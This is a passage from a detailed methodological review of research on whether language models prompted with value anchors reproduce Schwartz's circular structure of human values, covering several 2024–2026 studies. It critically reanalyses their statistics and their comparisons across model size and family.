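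Copies don't distort the map if every anchor has the same number of them, because repeating a whole data set leaves its correlations unchanged. But they make the results look more certain than they are. A correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.40 with 300 independent respondents, but about −0.16 to 0.66 with 20.

The small number of anchors also matters because each value has only one description, and a different phrase for security might move the other values differently. Rozen and colleagues write that minor changes in wording produced consistent patterns in their early tests, but they give no figures. Using several descriptions per value would have shown how much of a profile comes from the value and how much from the wording, which more runs of the same description can't show.

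Both limits matter for the use Rozen and colleagues propose. They released 300 personas for each model and suggest that psychologists could use such data to test hypotheses and try out new questionnaires. A psychologist who did so would have to treat all the runs from one anchor as a single group, and would have about twenty cases instead of 300.

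## How scores change with distance from the anchored value

A circular map can't show whether the other values follow the circle, because profiles in which no values conflict can produce the same map. A direct test has to sort the scores by distance from the anchored value, which Rozen and colleagues did in a short follow-up analysis. In five of their six models, the average score peaked at the anchored value and fell and rose in a wave around the circle. Gemma 2 9B didn't show this pattern, even though its map was one of the two closest to the human map.

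### Rotating the profiles

Each anchor should put the peak of the profile in a different place, so averaging the profiles without aligning them would blur the peaks together. Rozen and colleagues therefore arranged the nineteen values in circular order and rotated each profile until the anchored value sat at position 0. Position 3 then holds the value three places after the anchor, which is power–dominance when the anchor is stimulation and personal security when the anchor is power–dominance. They averaged the nineteen scores at each position from 0 to 18 to get one curve per model. Positions 1 and 18 are both one step from the anchor, on opposite sides.

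The anchored value has the highest average, its neighbours score "similarly high", and more distant values score lower. Rozen and colleagues call the curves sinusoidal for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, both Llama models and Gemma 2 27B. A sinusoid that peaks at position 0 has its lowest point on the far side of the circle, at positions 9 and 10. They give no figures in the text for the height of the waves or the quality of the fit, so it's unclear whether a cosine fits the curves better than a straight-line decline.

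The high scores next to the anchor are weaker evidence for the circle than they seem, because seven of the nineteen neighbouring pairs belong to the same basic value, as the two kinds of power do. If a model raised only the values that share a basic value with the anchor, each by as much as the anchor itself, the curve would still show 37 per cent of the full rise at one step and 5 per cent at two steps. The scores from three steps outwards are better evidence about the circle.

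Unlike the map, the curve also depends on the order of the values. The paper's appendix lists the anchors with universalism next to self-direction, but in people's answers benevolence is next to self-direction. If the models follow the human order and the analysis used the appendix's order, five values were two or three steps out of place, and a true cosine would keep about 84 per cent of its height. Such a mistake would slightly weaken a real wave, but it wouldn't explain why five models have one.

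### Why popularity cancels out

Some values score high whatever the anchor is. For GPT-4 and Gemini at temperature 0, the seven values with the highest averages across the anchored runs are the narrower values within universalism, benevolence and self-direction, which fill seven consecutive places on the circle. Scores in a profile anchored on universalism would therefore fall with distance from the anchor even if anchoring had no effect, and scores in a profile anchored on power would rise. GPT-4's averages differ widely, from 1.26 for universalism–tolerance to −2.14 for power–dominance.

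Rotating and averaging removes these differences. Write the score of value *v* under anchor *a* as

score(*a*, *v*) = *m* + *e*(*a*) + *p*(*v*) + *f*(*k*)

Here *m* is the general level of the answers, *e*(*a*) is the amount by which anchor *a* raises or lowers all of them, and *p*(*v*) is the usual popularity of value *v*. The circle's prediction is about the last term, *f*(*k*), which is the effect of being *k* places after the anchor.

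Now take the nineteen scores at one position. Each comes from a different anchor and a different value, so every anchor and every value appears exactly once. Their average is

average(*k*) = *m* + (average of all *e*) + (average of all *p*) + *f*(*k*)

The first three terms are the same at every position. Any difference between two points on the curve must come from *f*.

Because *e*(*a*) drops out, adding the same amount to every score in a profile only moves the curve up or down. Centring subtracts the same amount from all nineteen scores, so it can't create a slope between near and far values. Rozen and colleagues write that they set "the anchored value to zero", which could mean its position or its score. For the same reason, the curve has the same shape either way.

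Differences in popularity cancel out only if every value serves as an anchor equally often. If universalism and benevolence were the only anchors, part of the downward slope would come from their popularity. The formula also assumes that popular and unpopular values respond equally strongly to anchoring, which is unlikely on a six-point scale. A value that already gets mostly fives and sixes has little room to rise, while power has plenty. A two-point peak in the curve could therefore be an average of one-point rises for popular values and three-point rises for unpopular ones.

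### What the average can hide

Averaging also hides anchors that break the pattern. An invented example has two anchors and six values, in the order self-direction, achievement, power, conformity, benevolence and universalism. All six values are equally popular, because differences in popularity would not cancel out across only two anchors. With power as the anchor, the model follows the circle exactly. With universalism as the anchor, it raises every prosocial value (universalism, benevolence and conformity) by one point and lowers the other three by one point, regardless of their distance from universalism.

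| Places after the anchor | Anchored on power | Anchored on universalism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power +2 | Universalism +1 | +1.5 |
| 1 | Conformity +1 | Self-direction −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Benevolence −1 | Achievement −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Universalism −2 | Power −1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | Self-direction −1 | Conformity +1 | 0 |
| 5 | Achievement +1 | Benevolence +1 | +1 |

The universalism profile clearly breaks the pattern. Self-direction, which is next to universalism on the circle, falls as much as power, which is on the opposite side. Conformity is two steps away but rises as much as universalism itself. The average profile still falls steadily from the anchor to the opposite side and rises steadily on the way back. Combining positions at the same distance from the anchor makes the pattern look even more regular, giving 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

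An average over nineteen anchors can hide more exceptions. If fourteen anchors produced a perfect cosine and the other five produced the same cosine upside down, the average would still be a perfect cosine, at 47 per cent of the original height. A reader could not tell from the shape of the curve that five anchors had the reverse of the predicted effect.

A model could produce a wave without responding to distance at all. Schwartz's circle has a personal half (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power) and a social half (the other five basic values). Suppose a model raises every value in the anchor's half by one point and lowers every value in the other half by one point. With self-direction as the anchor, power rises by a point although it's four steps away, while the adjacent value, universalism, falls by a point. Averaged over all ten anchors, the scores from zero to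 five steps are +1.0, +0.6, +0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0. These averages fall in a straight line, but their correlation with a cosine wave is 0.99.

Such a model would have learned one real opposition between two groups of values, but nothing about the order within each group. A published curve that looks roughly sinusoidal can't rule this out. The curve also describes an average response, which may not match the response to any single anchor. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, limits the finding about the map to a model under one particular prompt.

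### Gemma 2 9B

Rozen and colleagues don't describe the curve they found for Gemma 2 9B or suggest why it differs. They conclude that the decline with distance explains why value anchoring reproduces the human correlations, but Gemma 2 9B is a problem for that explanation because it lacks the wave and still has a disparity of only 0.10. GPT-4 has the wave but also the worst map of the six.

A model can have a good map and no wave, because MDS doesn't use the information about which anchor produced which profile. For example, a model could produce nineteen perfect cosine profiles but assign them to the anchors in mirror order, so that the anchor three places after self-direction gets the profile that belongs three places before self-direction, and so on around the circle. The set of profiles is unchanged, so the map is still a perfect circle, but the rotated average is flat.

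No real model is likely to be wrong in such an orderly way. More plausibly, the anchored value and its close neighbours rise while the other values stay level. These profiles can also produce a perfectly circular map, but their average is a bump on a flat line. Or the anchors may have only a weak effect on this model. Correlations ignore the size of changes, so a shallow wave can produce the same map as a tall one if the noise is small too. It may be relevant that Gemma 2 9B's map was almost as good when the prompt contained only a name and the temperature was 0.7. An unusual ranking of the values can't be the reason, because popularity cancels for this model as for the others.

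### Checking each anchor separately

With nineteen anchors and nineteen values, each model has 361 average scores. Rozen and colleagues publish two summaries of these scores: each value's average across all anchors, which mostly reflects how popular the value is, and the average at each position relative to the anchor. Neither summary shows how individual anchors depart from the average pattern.

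The full table of 361 scores would be enough to identify anchors with flat or reversed profiles. One would subtract each value's average across all anchors, then check whether the remaining scores fall with distance from each anchor. The height of the wave and its fit to a cosine could then be reported for each anchor. If a model only divided the values into two halves, its scores would drop suddenly at the boundary instead of declining gradually. For Gemma 2 9B, the table would show whether the profile has a narrow bump or a peak in the wrong place. The spread across anchors would also provide a margin of error for the average curve.

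*Value Faces* (2026) measures the values that people display in conversations and reports correlations both for individual pairs of values and for each distance on the circle. The average correlation falls at every step, from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposite ones. The rank correlation between distance and these averages would be −1, but the paper reports −0.54. That figure must therefore describe the individual pairs, many of which don't follow the order of the averages.

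The data that Rozen and colleagues released may allow such a check. In October 2024 they offered their code only on request, but the conference version comes with code and six datasets of 300 personas each. Six datasets can't cover every combination of six models, five prompts and two temperatures. The check requires anchored runs and a record of the anchor used for each profile, and the paper doesn't specify whether the datasets include both. Without the recorded anchors, a researcher would have to guess each anchor from the value that rose most, which would guarantee a peak at position 0.

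Repeating the experiment might be easier. The appendix lists all the anchors, and four of the six models, including Gemma 2 9B, are open. At temperature 0, nineteen completed questionnaires per model, or thirty-eight with both the male and female versions, would be enough for a first table.

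## Tests with other prompts and other measures, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) published the effect of every anchor on every value in *Value Portrait*, though only for the ten basic values and one model, GPT-4o. They anchored the model on each value in turn and reported all hundred changes, using a new measure instead of the PVQ. Later studies scored free text, anchored two values at once, or told the model not to value something. The main oppositions of the circle appear in all of these studies, but individual values often don't fit the pattern.

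### Every pair of values for GPT-4o

Han and colleagues collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, Reddit or an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. They asked 681 people to rate how similar the answers were to their own thoughts and to complete the PVQ-21. About 46 people rated each answer. An answer counts as an item for a value if people's ratings of it correlate with their scores on that value at 0.3 or more. To score a model, Han and colleagues ask it to rate the same answers, average its ratings over six versions of the prompt, and centre the results.

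The anchor is a short profile saying that the model holds a value, such as power, followed by a one-sentence definition of that value. The table shows how far GPT-4o's scores with an anchor differ from its scores without one. The values are in circular order, and the change in the anchored value is in bold.

| Anchor | Self-dir. | Stim. | Hed. | Ach. | Power | Sec. | Conf. | Trad. | Ben. | Univ. |
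|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | **+0.48** | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.12 | −0.14 | +0.39 | −0.29 | −0.17 | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| Stimulation | +0.24 | **+0.33** | +0.67 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.23 | −0.29 | +0.14 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| Hedonism | +0.07 | +0.24 | **+0.77** | +0.17 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.89 | −0.83 |
| Achievement | +0.63 | +0.10 | −0.28 | **+0.19** | +0.18 | +0.29 | +0.26 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
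| Power | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.18 | +0.49 | **+0.55** | +0.47 | +0.30 | −0.35 | −0.86 | −1.10 |
| Security | +0.84 | −0.67 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.07 | **+0.56** | +0.54 | +0.17 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Conformity | +0.36 | −0.24 | −0.33 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.45 | **+0.38** | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| Tradition | −0.12 | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.14 | −0.05 | +0.57 | +0.75 | **+0.70** | −0.75 | +0.16 |
| Benevolence | +0.44 | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.27 | +1.08 | +0.41 | +0.21 | **+0.11** | +0.24 |
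| Universalism | +0.48 | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.22 | −0.41 | +0.59 | −0.03 | +0.33 | +0.05 | **+0.66** |

Anchoring on power lowered universalism by 1.10 points and raised achievement by 0.49, as the circle predicts. In their discussion, Han and colleagues name eleven pairs of values, five opposed and six compatible, and conclude that GPT-4o behaves as expected. In all eleven pairs, anchoring on either value moves the other in the predicted direction. But ten values form 45 pairs, and the worst exceptions are not among the eleven.

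Sorting all hundred changes by circular distance gives a fairer summary:

| Steps from the anchored value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | +0.47 | +0.22 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.23 | −0.18 |

These averages correlate at 0.95 with a cosine wave. Adjacent values rose in 17 of 20 cases, and values four or five steps away fell in 24 of 30. The adjacent values gained less than half as much as the anchored value, whereas on a cosine wave they would gain 81 per cent as much.

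Part of the gain in neighbouring values comes from the measure itself, because one answer can count towards several values. Han and colleagues found 154 cases in which an answer correlated with two values in the same direction, and the two values were adjacent in 95 of them. If GPT-4o rates such an answer higher, both scores can go up. This overlap is rare between values more than two steps apart, so it hardly explains why values four or five steps away fell while those three steps away stayed level.

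Some values moved the same way under almost any anchor. Security rose under eight of the ten anchors, and its average change across all ten was an increase of 0.41. Benevolence fell by an average of 0.30. Han and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 25 personas based on demographic traits such as religion or age group, and all 25 raised security and lowered benevolence. These shifts therefore seem to come from giving the model any persona at all.

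The most conspicuous failure in the table is the benevolence anchor, which raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Compared with the average anchor, though, the benevolence anchor raised benevolence by 0.41 and security by 0.67, which shrinks the gap from 0.97 to 0.26. Benevolence also had less room to rise, because it was already the highest of the ten scores in all three dated versions of GPT-4o that Han and colleagues tested.

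After subtracting each value's average change, one can compare each anchor's profile with a cosine that peaks at the anchored value.

| Anchor | Correlation with the cosine |
|---|---|
| Power | 0.92 |
| Hedonism | 0.88 |
| Self-direction | 0.77 |
| Universalism | 0.77 |
| Tradition | 0.66 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 |
| Stimulation | 0.56 |
| Conformity | 0.41 |
| Achievement | 0.13 |
| Security | 0.00 |

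With only ten values in a profile, a correlation below about 0.63 could easily be chance. The average curve looks almost perfect even though two of the anchors show almost no trace of the circle. Anchoring on security raised self-direction, the value directly opposite, by 0.84, more than it raised security itself, and anchoring on self-direction raised security by 0.39. No answer counts for both values, so shared answers can't explain this. Security and self-direction were usually among the highest scores across the 44 models that Han and colleagues tested, so sensible advice from a chatbot may tend to express both.

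Anchoring worked much worse when GPT-4o had to write instead of rate. Han and colleagues first tried to produce their answers by telling GPT-4o to respond as a person deeply guided by one value. Only nine of the 80 answers correlated with the intended value in people's ratings, although 47 correlated with some value. For example, the power persona advised a lonely person to make connections in influential circles, which Han and colleagues describe as forced and exaggerated. GPT-4o can apparently recognise what suits a value better than it can write something that people with that value would agree with.

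### Five factors instead of ten values

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, question whether Schwartz's values are the right categories for models. They combined 33 models with 21 prompts and treated each of the 693 combinations as one respondent. One prompt was the default "You are a helpful assistant". The other twenty were the descriptions from Rozen and colleagues' anchors, including animal welfare and the swapped labels for power, worded to refer to an AI assistant that "desires" something, not to a person.

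Each respondent answered 123 requests for advice in its own words. One language model broke the answers into short statements, and another judged how far each statement supported or opposed each of 123 values. Ye and colleagues had extracted these values from earlier model-written text. They used principal component analysis to summarise groups of scores that rose and fell together as five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

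Ye and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to compare these factors with Schwartz's values. The method assigns each narrow value to a factor, calculates the correlations that grouping implies, and measures how far the actual correlations differ from them. A comparative fit index (CFI) of 1 is a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. For the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), lower is better and 0.08 is a common upper limit.

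| Grouping | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's four higher-order values | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz's ten basic values | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ye and colleagues' five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |

None of the three fits well, and the five factors have the worst RMSEA. The comparison also gives the new factors an advantage, because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of these data, dropped values that didn't fit clearly, and then tested them on the other half. For Schwartz's system, they used a text-embedding model to sort the same values into his categories by similarity of meaning. The test also checks only which values belong together, not whether the groups follow the order of the circle.

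The five factors predicted which of two models was safer with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the four higher-order values and 74 per cent for the ten basic values. The factors are therefore useful, but their accuracy has little to do with how values are arranged. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence in an appendix, where they correlate their factors with the ten basic values, listed here in circular order.

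| Basic value | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Social responsibility | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 | −0.32 | −0.30 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Power | 0.16 | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | −0.78 | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
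| Conformity | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Risk-taking correlates most with self-direction, and the correlations fall at each step around the circle in both directions to security, on the opposite side. This is the pattern Schwartz predicted for variables such as voting. A cosine wave that peaks at stimulation accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the differences in this column.

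The match is not very surprising, because the risk-taking factor includes values called stimulation and pleasure and counts conformity and tradition negatively. This makes it largely the same as Schwartz's contrast between openness to change and conservation. Rule-following resembles conservation, and social responsibility resembles self-transcendence. Self-competence fits the circle less well, because it correlates at 0.66 with achievement but only at 0.10 with power, which the circle places close to achievement.

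Rationality is the only factor without a clear counterpart among Schwartz's values, and Ye and colleagues see it as a difference between models and people. But Schwartz's list has no value for logic or evidence, so a rationality factor suggests that the list is incomplete for models, not that its values are in the wrong order. The five factors mostly describe the circle in different terms, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because 20 of the 21 prompts anchored the models on values, nearly all of them from the circle.

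### Anchoring two values at once

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, varied the strength of the anchor and combined several anchors in one prompt. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B, on 500 questions and dilemmas. They steered the models mainly through the prompt, extending Rozen and colleagues' anchor with four levels: strongly values (+2), slightly values (+1), slightly rejects (−1) and strongly rejects (−2). Showing the model three texts by someone who holds or rejects the value, instead of using the anchor, had similar but milder effects. Changing a model's internal activations gave only limited control.

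Kim and colleagues scored the answers by ranking. For each answer, Gemma 3 27B ranks it among five texts whose strength on the value is already known, and repeats this three times. The score *θ* comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which for two texts gives

*P*(answer ranked above text *j*) = *e*^*θ* / (*e*^*θ* + *e*^*θⱼ*)

An answer one unit stronger than a text should therefore rank above it 73 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues choose the *θ* that makes the observed rankings most likely and convert it to a scale from −10 to 10. Different models agree more when they rank texts than when they score them directly. With direct scoring, 48 per cent of the texts got positive scores from some models and negative scores from others, and ranking reduced this to 29 per cent.

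Even a single anchor affected the models unevenly across values. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower, while security was already high without an anchor and mostly moved down.

Anchoring two similar values had roughly additive effects, and when one anchor was stronger, the results followed the intended ratio. This suggests that anchoring a value raises its neighbour by less than a cosine implies. If the effects added up exactly and followed a cosine on the ten-value circle, anchors of +2 and +1 on adjacent values would raise them by 2.81 and 2.62 units, so swapping the strengths would make almost no visible difference. Kim and colleagues saw a clear difference, which agrees with the small gains of neighbouring values in GPT-4o.

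Opposed values competed, most clearly when the prompt told the model to reject both strongly. One score then fell a lot while the other fell only slightly or even rose, although Kim and colleagues had expected both to fall equally. In their example, conformity and hedonism, they write that conformity dominated.

The circle, however, predicts small, equal falls. Conformity and hedonism are four steps apart, so rejecting one should raise the other by 81 per cent as much as the first one falls. If the two effects add up, each value should fall by only 19 per cent of its usual amount. The circle explains why the model can't lower both values much, but not why it lowers one more than the other. Part of the imbalance may come from the values themselves, since both were hard to lower even alone. Kim and colleagues also calibrate each value separately and warn that the scores don't share a common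 scale, so a larger fall in one value may not mean a stronger effect.

They also raised some values indirectly. In the nineteen-value circle, face lies between power and security, and anchoring on those two together changed face about as much as anchoring on face itself. This is some evidence that the model's values follow the circle, because the prompt never mentioned face.

When a prompt anchored five values at once, at strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the strongest positive anchor had the largest effect. Telling a model to prize universalism strongly and reject benevolence strongly left benevolence close to neutral. Conformity, three steps from universalism, could fall even when the prompt asked for slightly more of it. Both results are in the direction the circle predicts.

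### Telling a model not to value something

Hyland and colleagues tested rejection more systematically, with the PVQ-RR and GPT-4o-mini. They used 21 prompts, one affirming and one negating each of the ten basic values plus a neutral persona, and ran each 300 times. If value profiles follow the circle, rejecting a value should turn the cosine wave upside down, which moves its peak to the opposite side. A persona that rejects power should therefore resemble one that prizes universalism.

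To compare the personas, Hyland and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which draws a map that separates known groups as clearly as possible. Four clusters appeared:

| Affirmed values | Negated values |
|---|---|
| Conformity, security, tradition | Self-direction, stimulation |
| Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conformity, tradition |
| Benevolence, universalism | Power |
| Power | Benevolence, universalism |

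Every persona in these clusters is on the correct side of the circle. The way the personas group together supports the four higher-order values but gives no evidence about the order of values within each group. The separation between clusters means little, because the method is designed to find it and 300 runs of one prompt are nearly identical. Hyland and colleagues place 16 of the 20 value personas in clusters. Negated achievement was scattered across the map, and they don't assign affirmed achievement, negated hedonism or negated security to any cluster.

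The wording of the prompts makes some of these results hard to interpret. For the negated values, Hyland and colleagues took the three traits from opposites in WordNet. The persona that doesn't value self-direction is "dependant, subordinate" and susceptible, which nearly describes someone who conforms. The model may have responded to these words rather than to what rejecting self-direction implies. The result for negated power is better evidence because none of its traits (weakness, knowledge and "fairy") suggests concern for other people.

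Negated achievement has the traits "state, incapable, stupid". Hyland and colleagues report that this persona seemed to give every item one of the two lowest ratings, and they call it unsuccessful. A model that takes the persona to be incapable may well reject every description of someone with a goal. After centring, such a profile is almost flat and has no position on the circle. The failure probably reflects the choice of traits more than achievement itself. Affirmed values have odd traits too, such as "moral philosophy" for hedonism.

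Negating security failed in another way. The negated persona scored lower on personal security than the neutral one, but higher than the human median. These findings are compatible because only the human comparison used centred scores. Rejecting security may have lowered most of the other ratings too, which would leave security's relative priority unchanged.

Hyland and colleagues also pooled all 6,300 runs and computed the correlations between the nineteen values. Universalism correlated positively with benevolence, and self-direction with stimulation and hedonism. Humility correlated negatively with power, and self-direction with conformity and tradition. The researchers mark correlations as significant at the 0.001 level. A correlation of 0.04 would reach that level with 6,300 independent respondents, but with 21, one for each prompt, it would have to be about 0.67.

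The same problem affects their *t*-values, several of which are above 100. For two groups of 300 runs,

*t* = (difference between the averages / *s*) × √150

where *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group. For tradition, *t* is 155, so the affirmed persona scored 12.7 spreads higher than the neutral one. Among people, a difference of 0.8 spreads already counts as large. But *s* here measures how much GPT-4o-mini varies when it answers the same prompt again, not how much people differ from each other. Since the scale is only five points wide, a difference of 12.7 spreads is possible only if *s* is below 0.4.

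*t* also depends on the number of runs. With 30 runs per persona instead of 300, the same difference for tradition would give a *t* of 49. So the *t*-values can't show that tradition moved further than universalism–tolerance, whose *t* is 20.

### Asking the items one at a time

When Hyland and colleagues gave each item its own prompt, the items for one value stopped varying together. They concluded that a model needs context to reason coherently about values. Rozen and colleagues, by contrast, found similar anchored maps when they gave two Llama models the items one after another.

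Using separate prompts is enough to explain the vanishing reliability, without reference to the model's values. When every item has its own prompt, the model's other answers aren't in its context, so random variation in one answer can't affect the next. Cronbach's alpha must then be close to zero, even for a model with perfectly coherent values. Within a single prompt, earlier answers influence later ones, and alpha can rise.

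Anchors change this because they shift all the items for a value together. Suppose a value's true level varies across anchors with a standard deviation of one point, and each answer adds random noise with a standard deviation of half a point. Two items for that value then correlate at 0.80, and three items have an alpha of 0.92, even if the model answers each one separately. Without differences between anchors, the same items have an alpha of zero. Hyland and colleagues tested the separate format without anchors, so their result doesn't conflict with the one for Llama. They also found that asking the items in sequence within one conversation worked nearly as well as putting them all in one prompt, with 15 reliable scales instead of 16.

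The format does affect which values the model prefers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o-mini's average for societal security was 1.71 with each item in its own prompt, 2.79 with all the items in one prompt and 4.28 in a conversation. After centring, these scores are −1.2, −0.5 and +0.6, so the model rated societal security well below its average value in the first format and above it in the third. Hyland and colleagues put all the items in one prompt for their anchored runs. Societal security starts low in that format, which may partly explain why it stayed below the human median even when they anchored the model on security.

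## Model size and model family

Larger language models mostly match the human map of values better than smaller models from the same family, but the evidence is only four pairs of models, and one pair shows the opposite. A model's family often matters more than its size. These comparisons come from the experiment by Rozen and colleagues and a follow-up released in May 2026.

### Seven models, ten anchors

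In the follow-up, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) anchored seven models on each of the ten basic values. Their anchors name and describe the value. The one for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and adds that this person values status, prestige and control over people and resources. The descriptions come from a 1995 paper by Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv, and some are more detailed. The anchor for tradition, for example, also mentions being humble and devout.

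Each model answered the PVQ-40 questionnaire 100 times with each anchor at temperature 0.7, which gives 1,000 completed questionnaires per model but only ten different anchors. Yehudai and colleagues then computed the correlations between the ten values, drew an MDS map and compared it with a human one. The table shows similarity, which they define as 1 minus the Procrustes disparity, as a percentage. The columns differ in the proportions in which they mix the runs.

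| Model | Equal | Human | Human, smoothed | Human + unanchored | By fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL (Google) | 78.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 83.6 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 79.5 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 84.4 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 75.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
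| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 80.8 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Average | 79.4 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |

In the "equal" mix, each anchor supplies a tenth of the runs. The next three mixes use a 2020 study by Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, who found that up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value. The "human" mix leaves these people out and weights each anchor by how often its value is dominant among the rest. The "smoothed" mix divides the 53 per cent equally among the ten anchors, and the "human + unanchored" mix gives that share to runs with no anchor.

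The last mix gives more weight to anchors whose runs had human-like correlations. All runs with the same anchor use the same prompt, so these correlations reflect only random variation between repeats. It isn't surprising that this mix did slightly worse than the equally weighted mix.

### Why adding unanchored runs helped

Adding unanchored runs gave the best score for six of the seven models. Replacing equal weights with human weights raised the average from 79.4 to 80.9, and adding the unanchored runs raised it by another 1.9 points. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that a model without an anchor is the best stand-in for people with no dominant value.

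One might think that a population of people who each champion one value is too extreme, and that the unanchored runs make it more moderate. But moderation alone can't change the map, because correlations ignore the size of the differences between respondents. For any two values *a* and *b*, the covariance (the average product of their deviations from the mean) in the mixed population is

cov = *w* · cov(anchored) + (1 − *w*) · cov(unanchored) + *w*(1 − *w*) · *Δa* · *Δb*

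Here *w* is the share of anchored runs, 0.47, and *Δ* is a value's average in the unanchored runs minus its average in the anchored runs. If the unanchored runs all gave the same answers, and those answers matched the anchored average, the last two terms would be zero. Every variance and covariance would then shrink to 47 per cent of its anchored-run value, and the correlations would not change.

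The unanchored runs can therefore change the map only if they vary among themselves or if their average differs from that of the anchored runs. Suppose that benevolence and universalism each have a variance of 1 in the anchored runs and correlate at 0.50. If the unanchored runs are identical and score one point higher on both values, the correlation in the mixed population is 0.67, even though the model's response to each anchor has not changed.

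A gap in this direction is plausible. In the earlier table of changes in GPT-4o's scores, benevolence and universalism were both higher without an anchor than on average across the ten anchors. Adding runs without an anchor would therefore move these two values closer together on the map, and they are also close together on the map of people's answers. The higher score may therefore come from the models' default profile rather than from a resemblance to people without a dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues didn't test this, for example by checking which correlations changed.

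### Larger and smaller models from one family

The two anchoring papers contain four pairs of models that differ mainly in size. The table gives the disparity for each, so lower is better. For the 2026 paper, the disparity is 1 minus the score with equal weights, and for the earlier paper it is the result at temperature 0.

| Pair | Source | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Yehudai and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.16 |
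| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Yehudai and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Rozen and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | Rozen and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The larger model fits better in three of the four pairs. If size made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, the larger model would still fit better in at least three pairs 31 per cent of the time. Two of those three pairs also come from successive versions of Llama, so they are hardly independent.

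Within each experiment, the direction of the difference between larger and smaller models is stable. The larger Llama 3 and GPT-OSS models also scored higher in the other four mixes, though these reuse most of the same runs. At temperature 0.7, the larger Llama 3.1 model still fitted better than the smaller one, and the larger Gemma 2 model still fitted worse. The size of the difference is less stable. When Rozen and colleagues presented the items one after another, the gap between the two Llama 3.1 models shrank from 0.08 to 0.04.

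The two GPT-OSS models may differ less in size than their names suggest. According to OpenAI's model card, they use only a small part of their parameters for each word, about 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger.

Greater size could improve the map without improving how well a model represents the relations between values. Han and colleagues found that, without an anchor, larger models in a family had more distinct preferences among the ten values, while smaller ones gave them all similar scores. If small models also respond more weakly to anchors, the same amount of random variation would distort their correlations more. Comparing how strongly the two models in each pair respond would test this, but neither paper reports response strength by size. Neither explanation easily accounts for the smaller Gemma 2 model's better map, especially as its average scores don't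 form a wave around the circle.

### Differences between families

Some small models fit better than much larger ones from other families. With equal weights, Llama 3 8B scored 79.5 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 75.7. Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 model, also did better than both GPT-OSS models, and Mixtral did better than Qwen3-235B. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that neither size nor general benchmark performance consistently predicts the fit.

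The earlier experiment had a similar result. GPT-4 had the worst anchored map of the six models, with a disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B. Model families differ in training data, architecture and fine-tuning all at once, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared more sizes and families, but they examined the models' internal activations instead of their questionnaire answers. They used the nineteen values from the refined theory plus objectivity. For each value, they collected 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one neutral answer. The average difference between a model's activations for the two answers gives a direction for that value. To test whether neighbouring values had more similar directions than opposite ones, they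 computed the rank correlation between the similarity of two values' directions and the cosine of the angle between those values on the circle.

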